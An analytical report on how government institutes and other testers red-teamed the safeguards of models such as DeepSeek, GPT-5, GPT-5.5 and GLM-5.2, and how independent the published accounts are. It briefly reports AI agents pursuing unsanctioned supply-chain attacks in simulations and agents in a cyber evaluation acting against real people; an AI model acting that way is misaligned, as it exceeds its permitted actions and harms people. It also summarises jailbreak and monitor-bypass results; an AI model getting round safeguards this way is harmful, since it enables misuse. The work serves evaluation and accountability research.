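TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives slightly different figures of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the US models on public jailbreak prompts. They probably come from another test in the same evaluation, because 94% falls outside the DeepSeek range.

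TechRepublic also reports that CAISI ran the models locally instead of using the developers' services. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are private. In a 2026 evaluation, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models to its own servers and used the American ones through cloud services, and it probably did the same here.

If the US models were tested through their developers' services, the comparison favoured them somewhat, because those services may apply filters that a downloaded model lacks. The 94% figure is therefore a good guide for a business that wants to run DeepSeek on its own computers, but it may exaggerate how easily someone could jailbreak DeepSeek's own app. The fairest American comparison would be gpt-oss, which anyone can also download.

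### Open weights, confidentiality or policy?

CAISI left its findings on ChatGPT agent for OpenAI to publish, so why did it publish its findings on DeepSeek itself?

Open weights certainly helped, because CAISI could download the models without asking DeepSeek, but they can't be the whole explanation. CAISI also named GPT-5 and Opus 4 in the evaluation, and it used gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, only as a comparison.

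Confidentiality probably explains more. CAISI had no agreement with DeepSeek restricting what it could publish, and it didn't need special access to send malicious requests to GPT-5. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators were free to publish independent tests of its released models. But CAISI had used early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how the system worked, so its findings about that system could have included OpenAI's confidential information.

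Special access hadn't always prevented the institutes from publishing unflattering findings under their own names. In late 2024, before they changed those names, they jointly published pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which appear in AISI's list of posts. The Claude evaluation, published about ten months before the September posts, covered safeguards, and the British institute had found several ways to jailbreak the model, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

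The best explanation for CAISI's choice of DeepSeek is President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI must also assess American systems, but in NIST's description the instruction to publish applies only to the Chinese ones. Commerce Secretary Lutnick welcomed the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI was independent of DeepSeek, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which wanted American companies to win the comparison.

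This doesn't make the figures wrong, and a gap between 94% and 8% is too large for small choices of method to explain. But this does affect which results reached the public. By that September, government testers had found universal jailbreaks of the classifiers Anthropic was running on models such as Opus 4. Someone who read only NIST's publications that month would have seen Opus 4 listed among the models that compared favorably with DeepSeek, and would have had to go to Anthropic to learn about the jailbreaks.

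### The jailbreak of GPT-5.5

In spring 2026, UK AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that included a test of the model's safeguards against malicious hacking. OpenAI described the same test in four sentences near the end of its system card. The table compares that description with the institute's findings as reported by Digital Watch and The Decoder (*GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*).

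| Point | UK AISI's findings, from press reports | OpenAI's system card |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of the jailbreak | All the malicious cyber queries OpenAI provided, including long agent tasks | The same |
| Time to develop it | Six hours | Six hours of expert red-teaming |
| Repairs | OpenAI updated its safeguards afterwards | OpenAI made "several updates" |
| Check of the final configuration | A configuration issue prevented it | The same, with the issue "in the version provided" |
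| Complete attacks on a simulated company network | 2 in 10 attempts | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Average success on expert-level hacking tasks | 71.4% | 66.7% |

The accounts of the safeguards match closely, even in the order of the points. The two organisations probably agreed on the text or worked from the same draft, which would be consistent with OpenAI's earlier statement that its system cards include passages written or agreed with evaluators.

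According to the accounts, UK AISI also tried to check the repairs in the final configuration but couldn't, because of a fault in the version it had received. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 anyway. In August 2025, it had similarly released GPT-5 while still patching a jailbreak that UK AISI had found. With GPT-5.5, readers at least learned that UK AISI had not confirmed the repairs, which is more than either company disclosed about any repair in September 2025.

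The Decoder says the fault was in "the deployed version", which would mean the product itself was faulty. OpenAI's wording suggests that only the copy it gave the testers had the fault. OpenAI supplied that copy and should know, so its account is more likely to be right.

The next paragraph of the card describes tests by other outside red-teamers and reports that the final configuration blocked every verified, high-severity cyber jailbreak "from these campaigns". That result doesn't cover UK AISI's jailbreak. OpenAI may have retried that attack itself, but it reports no result.

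OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published on 29 May 2026, used the same test as an example of good practice. It added that UK AISI had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build custom software for the attack, and argued that safeguard tests should match what a capable attacker could do. It didn't mention that the institute had been unable to verify the final configuration.

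The playbook also recommends that evaluators report which safeguards they tested, how they attacked them and how much time, money and effort they used, as far as security and confidentiality allow. The list doesn't include a retest after repairs. OpenAI's account of the 2025 biological tests gives no measure of effort, so it would fall short of the playbook's standard.

The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the seven hours in the trends report are hard to compare because the subjects, the queries and probably the attackers' tools were different. As testers get better AI tools, a safeguard could also grow stronger while the hours needed to break it stayed the same. In 2025 UK AISI had found subjects outside biology much easier to attack, so six hours for hacking might still mean that OpenAI's cyber safeguards had nearly caught up with the best biological ones.

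### Later results on named models

CAISI next published figures on US safeguards in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), another evaluation of a Chinese model. The assessment compares the open-weight GLM-5.2 with several other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. For the safeguard and hijacking tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, with their filters on.

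CAISI's cyber test consisted of 30 malicious requests. CAISI tried them first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model being tested. A similar test used sensitive questions about biology. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to develop software exploits when CAISI assigned this as an agent task without a malicious purpose. It answered the biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models. In the hijacking test, none of 31 public attacks worked on it. When CAISI used an automated system to tailor attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models.

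Unlike the DeepSeek summary, these results describe the actual American products, which makes them useful, but they are still a weak test of the safeguards. A product that stops every public jailbreak can still fail against an expert who spends six hours attacking it. The cyber test is also small. A model that refused all 30 requests could still comply with up to about 10% of similar ones (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Because GLM-5.2's weights are public, anyone who runs it can remove its safeguards, so CAISI's figures show only how far someone could get by prompting it.

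UK AISI has published more on named models since GPT-5.5, but mostly about what the models do unprompted. AISI says it found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during one of AISI's evaluations. Neither finding shows how well safeguards stop a malicious user.

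No title in that list mentions a second check of GPT-5.5's safeguards, but titles don't reliably show what a post covers. UK AISI's post on GPT-5.5, for example, is titled as an evaluation of cyber capabilities, and the short summary below the title doesn't mention the jailbreak. OpenAI could also have reported a later check in a system card.

GPT-5.5's system card suggests that the division of labour had changed since 2025. OpenAI credits CAISI with testing the model's biology and hacking abilities, and UK AISI with testing the model's hacking abilities and cyber safeguards. It credits expert red-teamers with testing the biological safeguards, without naming either institute there.

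### What a second account adds

One advantage of an institute publishing its own results is that readers can see where they differ from the developer's, as in the rows on hacking ability in the GPT-5.5 table. OpenAI's card gives lower figures for GPT-5.5 than UK AISI later published, although both give 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4 on the expert-level tasks. The differences are small, and UK AISI may have run more tests after OpenAI finished the card.

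Unlike any single company, an institute can also compare companies. Anthropic can't show from its own tests that its classifiers are better than OpenAI's monitors, and neither company can credibly report that every developer's safeguards have failed. UK AISI could rank the companies from its existing results but has chosen not to publish a ranking. CAISI's evaluations come closer to a ranking, though it selects the comparisons to measure a Chinese model.

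Neither account of the GPT-5.5 test gives the number of queries OpenAI supplied, so it is unclear how many "all" refers to. Neither reports how many flags the attack set off, or whether OpenAI would have banned a real user before the six hours were up. The biggest unknown is whether the jailbreak still worked on the product at launch, which UK AISI couldn't determine and OpenAI didn't disclose.

An institute's accounts of its own conduct need checking too. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and had resumed most of this work by 1 October, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Even with this disclosure, outsiders again depended on the responsible organisation for an account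 of what went wrong.

UK AISI also needs access to models to have results to publish, and that access isn't guaranteed. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports in September that the institute would not get access to the companies' new models. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to hold them back from British testers until a US review was complete, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In October, Narayan said that the institute was testing the latest generation, including the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name any OpenAI or Anthropic model. If the institute lost early access, it could still attack the public versions, as CAISI did for its GLM-5.2 comparison.

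## What other testers found in the same OpenAI systems

UK AISI was one of several outside testers that OpenAI invited to attack the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. It found a jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards. According to OpenAI, no other tester did so without making the model's answers much worse. The figures in the table come from OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent (July) and GPT-5 (August).

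| Tester | System | Access | Effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 experts with biosafety-relevant doctorates | ChatGPT agent | Pre-release web version with early safeguards | Not given | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | Not described | 40 hours over two weeks | Three weaknesses, each defeating some layers |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5 | API | 80 hours over one week | Several partial weaknesses, and a possible full bypass with much worse output |
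| Participants on Gray Swan's platform | GPT-5 | Gray Swan's online arena | 28,367 attempts | 277 jailbreak reports (0.98%) |
| 19 contracted experts with biology doctorates | GPT-5 | API | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 reports, 3 with practically useful content |
| UK AISI | GPT-5 | Prototypes, monitor design, content policy and the monitors' reasoning | Hours not given; work began in May | Several jailbreaks of the model's refusals, one of which beat every layer |

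### What the counts include

The 16 experts had all red-teamed OpenAI's reasoning models before. Each chose a rubric, a scoring sheet based on OpenAI's threat model, and tried to get the agent to score as high as possible on it. The total of 179 submissions overstates their success, because 69 were conversations the experts thought were safe but wanted OpenAI to look at. In 25 of those 69, the agent had been too cautious.

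OpenAI says that before launch it either fixed each of the 16 high-scoring cases or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It doesn't say how many fell into each group, so it's unclear how many were real safeguard failures.

FAR.AI, which tested the same product for 40 hours, warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, which made the monitoring a potential "single point of failure". FAR.AI still considered this approach more robust than checking only the final answer, and it found ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

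OpenAI also gave people with no background in biosafety hour-long quizzes on producing anthrax and abrin, a plant toxin. The average score on abrin was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, the scores were 36.9% and 37.8%. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it may have missed a modest one. The results also provide little evidence about how a novice would perform using a jailbreak shared by someone more skilled.

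Half of the 19 experts contracted to test GPT-5 had substantial experience of attacking OpenAI's models through the API. OpenAI chose the others for their background in computational biology. The experts shared discoveries in a Slack channel and produced about one report for every eight hours of work. Most of the reports contained some forbidden biological content, but OpenAI judged only three to be practically useful for developing a weapon, or about one for every 127 hours of work. OpenAI says its monitor would have blocked all three.

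Gray Swan's participants worked on ten biological weapons rubrics. OpenAI sorted their 277 reports into six types of jailbreak and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. OpenAI attributes the other two to grading errors and did not consider those answers harmful.

That is encouraging, but the effective sample is smaller than 58, because ten examples of one type probably share the same weakness and a monitor that catches one will tend to catch the rest. If all 58 examples were independent, the monitor's true miss rate could be as high as about 5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If they amount to only six independent successes, the upper limit is 39%.

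The phrase "would have been blocked" suggests that OpenAI ran the monitor on at least some of these conversations afterwards. That is an easier test for the monitor than a live attack, because people who can't see it block an answer have no reason to look for a way around it. But OpenAI's description is not entirely clear. OpenAI also says that participants trying to jailbreak the system were blocked every four messages on average, and that a prototype of the monitoring system was running during the contracted experts' campaign. It doesn't explain whether the three useful answers got past that prototype or whether the prototype flagged them without blocking them.

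Two separate red-teaming campaigns suggest that gpt-5-thinking was only moderately safer than o3. In one, red-teamers who held or were studying for doctorates compared the two models' answers and judged gpt-5-thinking's safer 60% of the time, with a confidence interval of about 53% to 67%. In the other, red-teamers tried to get the fullest possible answers from one model at a time. The two models scored similarly, though o3's answers often revealed slightly more.

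### Two accounts of FAR.AI's test

OpenAI's system card says FAR.AI found "a potential end-to-end attack" on GPT-5 that bypassed the monitoring but substantially degraded the model's answers. It also says FAR.AI found no jailbreak that evaded every layer of safeguards and still produced high-quality output.

FAR.AI's own newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, makes the result sound more serious. It says the team "managed to fully bypass all real-time safeguards" and doesn't mention any loss of quality. It also says OpenAI mitigated the vulnerability before deployment.

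Both accounts probably describe the same attack, and both could be accurate. "Real-time safeguards" would include the refusals and the monitor but not later account bans, and an attack can bypass all of them and still produce poor answers. Each organisation left out the detail that suited it less. OpenAI was launching a product, while FAR.AI was announcing new funding and seeking more.

The disagreement is about severity. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, later complained about such disagreements in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). They write that AI companies listen to FAR.AI but contest the severity of its findings and set the timetable for repairs on their own. They add that developers have an incentive to understate severity because a successful universal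 jailbreak hurts their reputation. They don't mention the GPT-5 test, so it isn't clear whether they had it in mind.

Measuring how much worse the answers became would help settle the question. FAR.AI's description would be better if the answers were still nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's, and OpenAI's would be better if they were mostly useless.

### Why UK AISI got further

OpenAI says UK AISI succeeded partly because inside access let the institute find weaknesses more easily than malicious users could. This is plausible, since the testers could read the monitor's reasoning. It is also convenient for OpenAI, because it implies that a real attacker would have had a much harder time.

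Skill probably mattered too. A doctorate in biology helps someone recognise a dangerous answer, but it doesn't teach them how to defeat a classifier. FAR.AI's specialists in attacking AI systems got closer to a full bypass in 80 hours than the 19 biologists did in 380, although both groups worked through the API. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, estimates that for some models, an attacker with jailbreaking expertise could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as FAR.AI's automated toolkit found with little effort.

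The biologists' 380 hours also show that time alone can't explain the results. But UK AISI had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards since May, and OpenAI says it didn't tie that work to any one launch. So UK AISI's testers could apply what they had learned from o3 and ChatGPT agent to GPT-5, which used the same monitoring models as ChatGPT agent. FAR.AI had also tested ChatGPT agent, but its two tests took only three weeks in total.

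The testers also worked to different standards. OpenAI counted the biologists' reports as serious only if they contained specific information that would help someone develop a weapon. For UK AISI's jailbreak, OpenAI reported that the attack evaded every layer but not how useful the answers were, so the card doesn't show whether the jailbreak would meet the standard applied to the biologists. FAR.AI may also have succeeded if evading every layer is enough.

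Another possibility is that the testers attacked different versions. FAR.AI says OpenAI dealt with its bypass before release, but UK AISI's was still awaiting a patch when GPT-5 came out. OpenAI doesn't date the individual tests, so UK AISI may have attacked a stronger version than FAR.AI did, or a prototype with a weakness that FAR.AI had no chance to find.

Skill and inside access together seem the most likely explanation, but these tests can't separate their effects from the effect of time because UK AISI had all three. OpenAI reports no experiment of the kind needed to separate them, in which equally skilled teams attack the same version for the same number of hours and only some of them can see the monitor's reasoning.

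### How much a failed attack proves

If a tester with little access or skill fails to find a universal jailbreak, that is only weak evidence that a system is safe. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a universal jailbreak, and a tester would find it 20% of the time if it existed. If the tester fails, the chance that the jailbreak exists falls only to 44%. If a tester who would find it 90% of the time failed instead, the chance would fall to 9%.

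UK AISI had a jailbreak that got past GPT-5's monitor, but a reader who saw only the results from the 19 experts and the Gray Swan campaign would have concluded that the monitor stopped every dangerous answer. Unless UK AISI attacked a weaker version, those other testers missed the vulnerability.

In 2026, FAR.AI's automated toolkit found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using the toolkit would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, but warned that this result was "not a certificate of safety". Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

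Failed attacks are more informative about ordinary misuse. Nineteen biologists working together apparently failed to get past GPT-5's monitor, so a lone biologist with no special access would probably struggle too. But that person could still get past it if someone else found a jailbreak and shared it.

Tests also don't show whether OpenAI applied its policy well in daily use. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Wall Street Journal reported that employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, though it isn't clear how many of these involved a jailbreak.

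### The uninvited tests

Within days of GPT-5's release, several security firms announced that they had jailbroken it. NeuralTrust gradually steered the model into explaining how to make an incendiary device, which took three messages according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*. Tenable reported a similar result after four messages.

SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and published scores out of 100%, where higher is better.

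| SPLX category | No safety instructions | Basic safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Safety | 13.6% | 57.1% |
| Business alignment | 1.7% | 43% |

The first column is for the raw model without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer normally gives a model), according to SecureWorld's *GPT-5 Under the Microscope*. SPLX also found that the older GPT-4o did better than GPT-5. SPLX co-founder Ante Gojsalic called GPT-5's performance "terrible" in CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025).

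OpenAI answered CyberScoop's questions by citing StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark. On it, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe answers at least 99.5% of the time, and gpt-5-main, the faster model, did so between 93% and 98% of the time, depending on the subject. These scores don't contradict SPLX's, because OpenAI and SPLX used different attacks and graded different things. For example, SPLX's "business alignment" score covers whether a model promotes a competitor's products, which is unrelated to weapons.

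None of this tests OpenAI's claims about its biological safeguards. The monitor checks only biological content, so a conversation about an incendiary device should never reach it. The firms may also have attacked a model without the monitor. OpenAI says its biological filters cover all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and its mini version, but it doesn't mention gpt-5-main, and neither CyberScoop nor SC Media reports which model the firms used. The firms were mostly testing the model's own refusals, so their poor results don't show whether the monitor worked.

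NeuralTrust and SPLX both sell security services, so they benefit from showing that a famous new model is unsafe by default but improves with added protection. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the scores, especially SPLX's, since SPLX chose both the attacks and the categories. It is a weaker reason to doubt the jailbreaks themselves, because NeuralTrust and Tenable separately reported getting the same kind of forbidden instructions. Their results also fit UK AISI's later finding that safeguards were often much weaker outside biology.

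### Which testers published their own results

OpenAI's cards are the only public source on the work of the groups of 16 and 19 experts. The same seems to be true of Gray Swan's biological campaign and FAR.AI's test of ChatGPT agent. FAR.AI published one paragraph about GPT-5 in its newsletter and promised more information after a disclosure period, but no fuller report seems to be public.

Gray Swan has published results from another contest, run with UK AISI, in which participants attacked AI agents. Seven of the models appeared under code names at their developers' request.

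Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, published its conclusions about GPT-5 in a blog post on the day the model was released. According to OpenAI's system card, more than 70 Microsoft experts took part in the testing, and automated tools generated nearly a million hostile conversations across 18 kinds of harm, including help with biological weapons. Microsoft found the model highly resistant to generic single-message jailbreaks but said tailored attacks over several messages occasionally worked. METR published a full report on GPT-5 with OpenAI's approval, but it covered what the model could do on its own rather than the safeguards against misuse.

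The experts who tested GPT-5 after its release couldn't publish freely either, because OpenAI required participants in its biological bug bounty to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications.

Even basic facts in the developer's system card can be hard to verify. In August 2025, CyberScoop quoted the GPT-5 card as saying that outside testers had spent "more than 9,000 hours" on red-teaming. The card now says more than 5,000, which matches the figure an OpenAI spokesperson gave SC Media that month. The lower figure is probably a correction, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI gives hours for only a few of the tests that make up the total.

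## Whether these disclosures count as independent verification

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists UK AISI and CAISI among the "independent organizations" that have tested the company's models. OpenAI wrote in its September 2025 post that outside expert analysis "builds accountability and trust" in its systems. Both statements plausibly describe the testing, but they are harder to defend as descriptions of what the public received, which was mostly the companies' own account of that testing.

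### Testing, advising, verifying and certifying

An outside body can test a safeguard by trying to break it, or advise the developer on what to change. It can verify a claim, such as that a known jailbreak no longer works. It can also certify a system, which means declaring that it meets a standard and taking some of the blame if it doesn't. People often call all of these "evaluation", so readers can easily assume that a tester verified or certified a system when it did not.

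The institutes tested the safeguards and also gave advice, but neither certified anything. Anthropic thanks them for their perspective on "evidence requirements, deployment monitoring, and rapid response capabilities", so their input went beyond finding jailbreaks. NIST wrote that CAISI had "assisted American AI developers" over the previous year.

It is less clear whether the red-teaming verified anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Red-teaming can refute some claims but is a poor way to confirm them. For example, one working universal jailbreak disproves the claim that a system has none, but failed attacks can't prove that claim.

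A developer's claim to have fixed a flaw is easier to check, because whoever found the flaw can rerun the original attack and then try variations. Of the useful checks the institutes could have made, this would have taken the least effort, but neither company's September post reports that an institute did it for any particular fix.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that both companies belong to, sorts outside assessments by purpose. "Confirmation" means checking the developer's own evaluations and reasoning. "Robustness" means applying the outsider's own methods, including attacks, and "supplementation" means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks. The Forum puts adversarial testing under robustness. But spending months finding weaknesses for a company to fix also resembles supplementation, which the Forum describes as less concerned with evaluating safety claims.

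### Seven questions about independence

A tester can be free to choose its attacks and still need permission to describe them, so the table lists each kind of influence separately for the three cases from 2025.

| Question | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's biological safeguards | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the claim and the queries? | Anthropic supplied prohibited requests and grading criteria. Unknown whether testers added their own. | OpenAI. Its policies defined misuse, and it supplied queries. | Apparently CAISI, which looked for ways to take over a session. Unknown whether OpenAI set limits. |
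| Who set the access? | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI before release; CAISI later attacked the public product |
| Who chose the method? | The institutes | UK AISI, sometimes in configurations that OpenAI built | CAISI |
| Who paid? | Probably taxpayers. Terms unknown. | Probably taxpayers. Terms unknown. |
| Who controlled publication? | Anthropic published. Unknown whether it could block the institutes. | OpenAI published. Some approval rule probably applied. | OpenAI published. Some approval rule probably applied. |
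| Who checked the repair? | Anthropic. Unknown whether the institutes did. | OpenAI. UK AISI attacked later versions, but no results for individual repairs are public. | OpenAI. Unknown whether CAISI did. |
| Could an adverse verdict have appeared? | Individual failures did. Unknown for an overall verdict. | Individual failures did, including one still awaiting repair. Unknown for an overall verdict. | A working attack did, after its repair. Unknown for an overall verdict. |

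The institutes were most independent in their choice of methods. They designed their own attacks, and neither company's post suggests that the developer told the testers which techniques to avoid.

The choice of queries is more debatable. A tester needs the company's policy to know what counts as a breach, and the Frontier Model Forum says adversarial testers should have clear definitions of acceptable content. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating the company's. These positions are compatible if the tester starts with the company's list and then adds queries that the company hasn't seen. Anthropic says its documents saved the testers from "searching blindly for weaknesses". That is a real benefit, but a developer's documents are unlikely to point testers to weaknesses the developer has overlooked.

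The companies describe at length the access they provided, but neither says whether it turned down any requests, so readers can't tell whether the institutes got all the access they wanted or accepted less. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards already allow. This would help the public only if someone disclosed the refusals.

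Funding is probably the least worrying part of these arrangements. Taxpayers fund both institutes, and OpenAI says its payments to third-party assessors never depend on the results. The companies presumably gave the institutes free use of the models, but it would be odd to object, since nobody can test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it.

Answering the last question in the table requires distinguishing adverse findings from adverse verdicts. The disclosures included several adverse findings, such as "We found a universal jailbreak." None gave an adverse verdict on any of the three systems, such as "These safeguards were too weak for the product to go on sale," and it's unclear whether any could have. UK AISI doesn't approve or reject releases, so it might have declined to give such a verdict even if nobody had stopped it.

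### The case for trusting the accounts

The best argument for the 2025 arrangement is that the testers did not depend on the companies for their income. UK AISI's testers, for example, are civil servants, who don't lose a fee if they annoy OpenAI. Financial auditing shows why this matters. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting. Those fees gave the firm a strong reason to keep Enron happy.

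Private AI evaluators will find it harder to be financially independent of the companies they evaluate. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees. There are so few leading AI companies that a specialist auditor could easily exceed that limit, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the companies pool their money in a common fund. That would make an evaluator less dependent on any single company, but the industry would still be paying for its own inspection, a problem that public funding avoids.

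However, a company can withhold access as well as fees. In 2025, institutes that specialised in testing unreleased models could get those models only from the companies. Brundage and colleagues point out that even when an auditor's payment doesn't depend on the result, the auditor may fear that future work or continued access does. The institutes had to worry about continued access, though not about future work.

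Another argument is that the companies admitted failures they could have kept quiet. This is good evidence that the failures were real, but weaker evidence about everything else. In September, each company presented its failures together with repairs or continuing improvements, which is a flattering way to present them. The admission that seems most damaging is in OpenAI's August system card, where the company disclosed that it was still patching a jailbreak of every layer of GPT-5's safeguards on the day it released the model.

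The institutes also linked to the posts, and AISI called the collaboration successful. This makes outright fabrication very unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence for specific claims about repairs.

### How readers received the disclosures

Some of the most favourable readings came in response to the July system card for ChatGPT agent, before either company had published its September post. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, published the day after the launch, said that the British institute had "made Agent safer". The newsletter's author believed this was the first time a government body had directly helped make a model safer, and called it a significant win for the institute.

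Transformer's evidence for this was OpenAI's own report of seven patched attacks, in which the company also called the institute's work "thorough and instructive". The newsletter was probably right, since finding real flaws before launch usually makes a product safer. But it was relying on the developer's account, including the developer's praise for its tester, even though it also complained that the public was relying on "a frayed patchwork of self-reporting".

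The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, published a similarly positive assessment by Teran, one of its consultants. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised the detailed system card and the extensive external red-teaming under the heading "Transparency and External Validation", but did not mention either institute. She also asked how robust the safeguards were against jailbreaking and how quickly OpenAI could detect malicious users, and wrote that the real test would be how the protections performed in practice.

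Teran's praise and her questions are consistent if she was judging OpenAI's openness and precautions. On that reading, she was right to prefer OpenAI's approach to that of a company that published nothing. Transformer made the same comparison with xAI, which had released Grok 4 a week earlier without any safety information. But even the most open company in an industry may have no independent check on its claims.

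Even specialists in auditing have described the results a little too generously. Brundage and colleagues write that testing by the two institutes identified safety issues that developers "then addressed before release". That was true of some issues, but not of the GPT-5 jailbreak or CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent. The mistake is small, but when the only detailed accounts come from developers, such mistakes always seem to favor them.

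### What auditing researchers ask for

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audits in several fields and argued that audits alone are unlikely to make developers accountable. They thought the results depend heavily on how the institutions around an audit work, including who gets access and what happens afterwards. By that standard, skilled red-teaming by the institutes can't make up for weak rules on publication.

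*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than send a model questions and read its answers. Access to the model's internal workings lets them mount stronger attacks, and documents about its development help them choose better tests. This argument partly supports the 2025 work, because the institutes had design documents and could see inside the filters, although neither company says it shared the models' weights.

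Longpre and colleagues were more concerned with people the companies had not invited. Their 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, called for standard reports of AI flaws, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a way to pass reports to every developer a flaw might affect. For example, a jailbreak of Claude might also work on ChatGPT. UK AISI was testing both, so it was well placed to notice, but neither company said in its post whether the institute could tell one company about an attack it had found on the other's model.

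Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told a Stanford workshop that companies usually "write their own tests and they grade themselves", a practice she criticised. In 2025 the companies did not grade themselves entirely, because the institutes carried out the attacks, but the companies did write up the results themselves.

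Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed alternative. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how far to trust an audit.

| Level | Typical work | What could still escape it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months, tests of several versions through an API, some private documents | Hidden systems, deliberate concealment, and gaps between paperwork and practice |
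| 2, moderate | Several months or more, deeper access, staff interviews, checks that the tested model is the deployed one | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years of monitoring, with authority to examine any area of concern | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including inspections of hardware | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

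They recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't think anyone can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

UK AISI's three months of work on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 involved more access than is typical of level 1 on this scale and had some features of level 2. But an audit at any level ends with a report in which the auditor states the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any reservations. UK AISI may have given OpenAI such a report in private, but the public didn't get one, so the disclosures fall short of even level 1.

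The missing report could have been short. It could have listed the hours spent, the jailbreaks found, the result of a retest, and how many queries came from OpenAI and how many from UK AISI. Outsiders could have learned more about the strength of the safeguards from one sentence with these facts than from OpenAI's entire section on biosecurity.

Government testers have also endorsed openness in principle. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for other evaluators to replicate the work where feasible. AISI summarises it as allowing "selective disclosure", so that evaluators can withhold dangerous datasets and jailbreak details. A short statement of effort and results would satisfy both parts of this advice.

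The proposal by Brundage and colleagues warrants caution, partly because several of its 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could benefit if audits became standard. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors with public oversight, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep experts, and partly to avoid giving one institution too much power. In 2025, though, the two government institutes had enough expertise to break the safeguards of two leading companies. Private auditors would also bring back the problem of fees. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2, though they call these figures very uncertain. Companies as large as Anthropic and OpenAI could easily afford either.

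### Testers who help to build what they test

Working closely with the developers over time made the institutes less independent but also more useful. Anthropic says it kept daily communication channels open with them during critical phases, and that sustained work let them find more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation would. OpenAI also considers continuing collaboration more valuable than one-off tests before a release. Both companies are probably right, because a tester who has seen several versions of a filter knows a lot about where to attack the next one.

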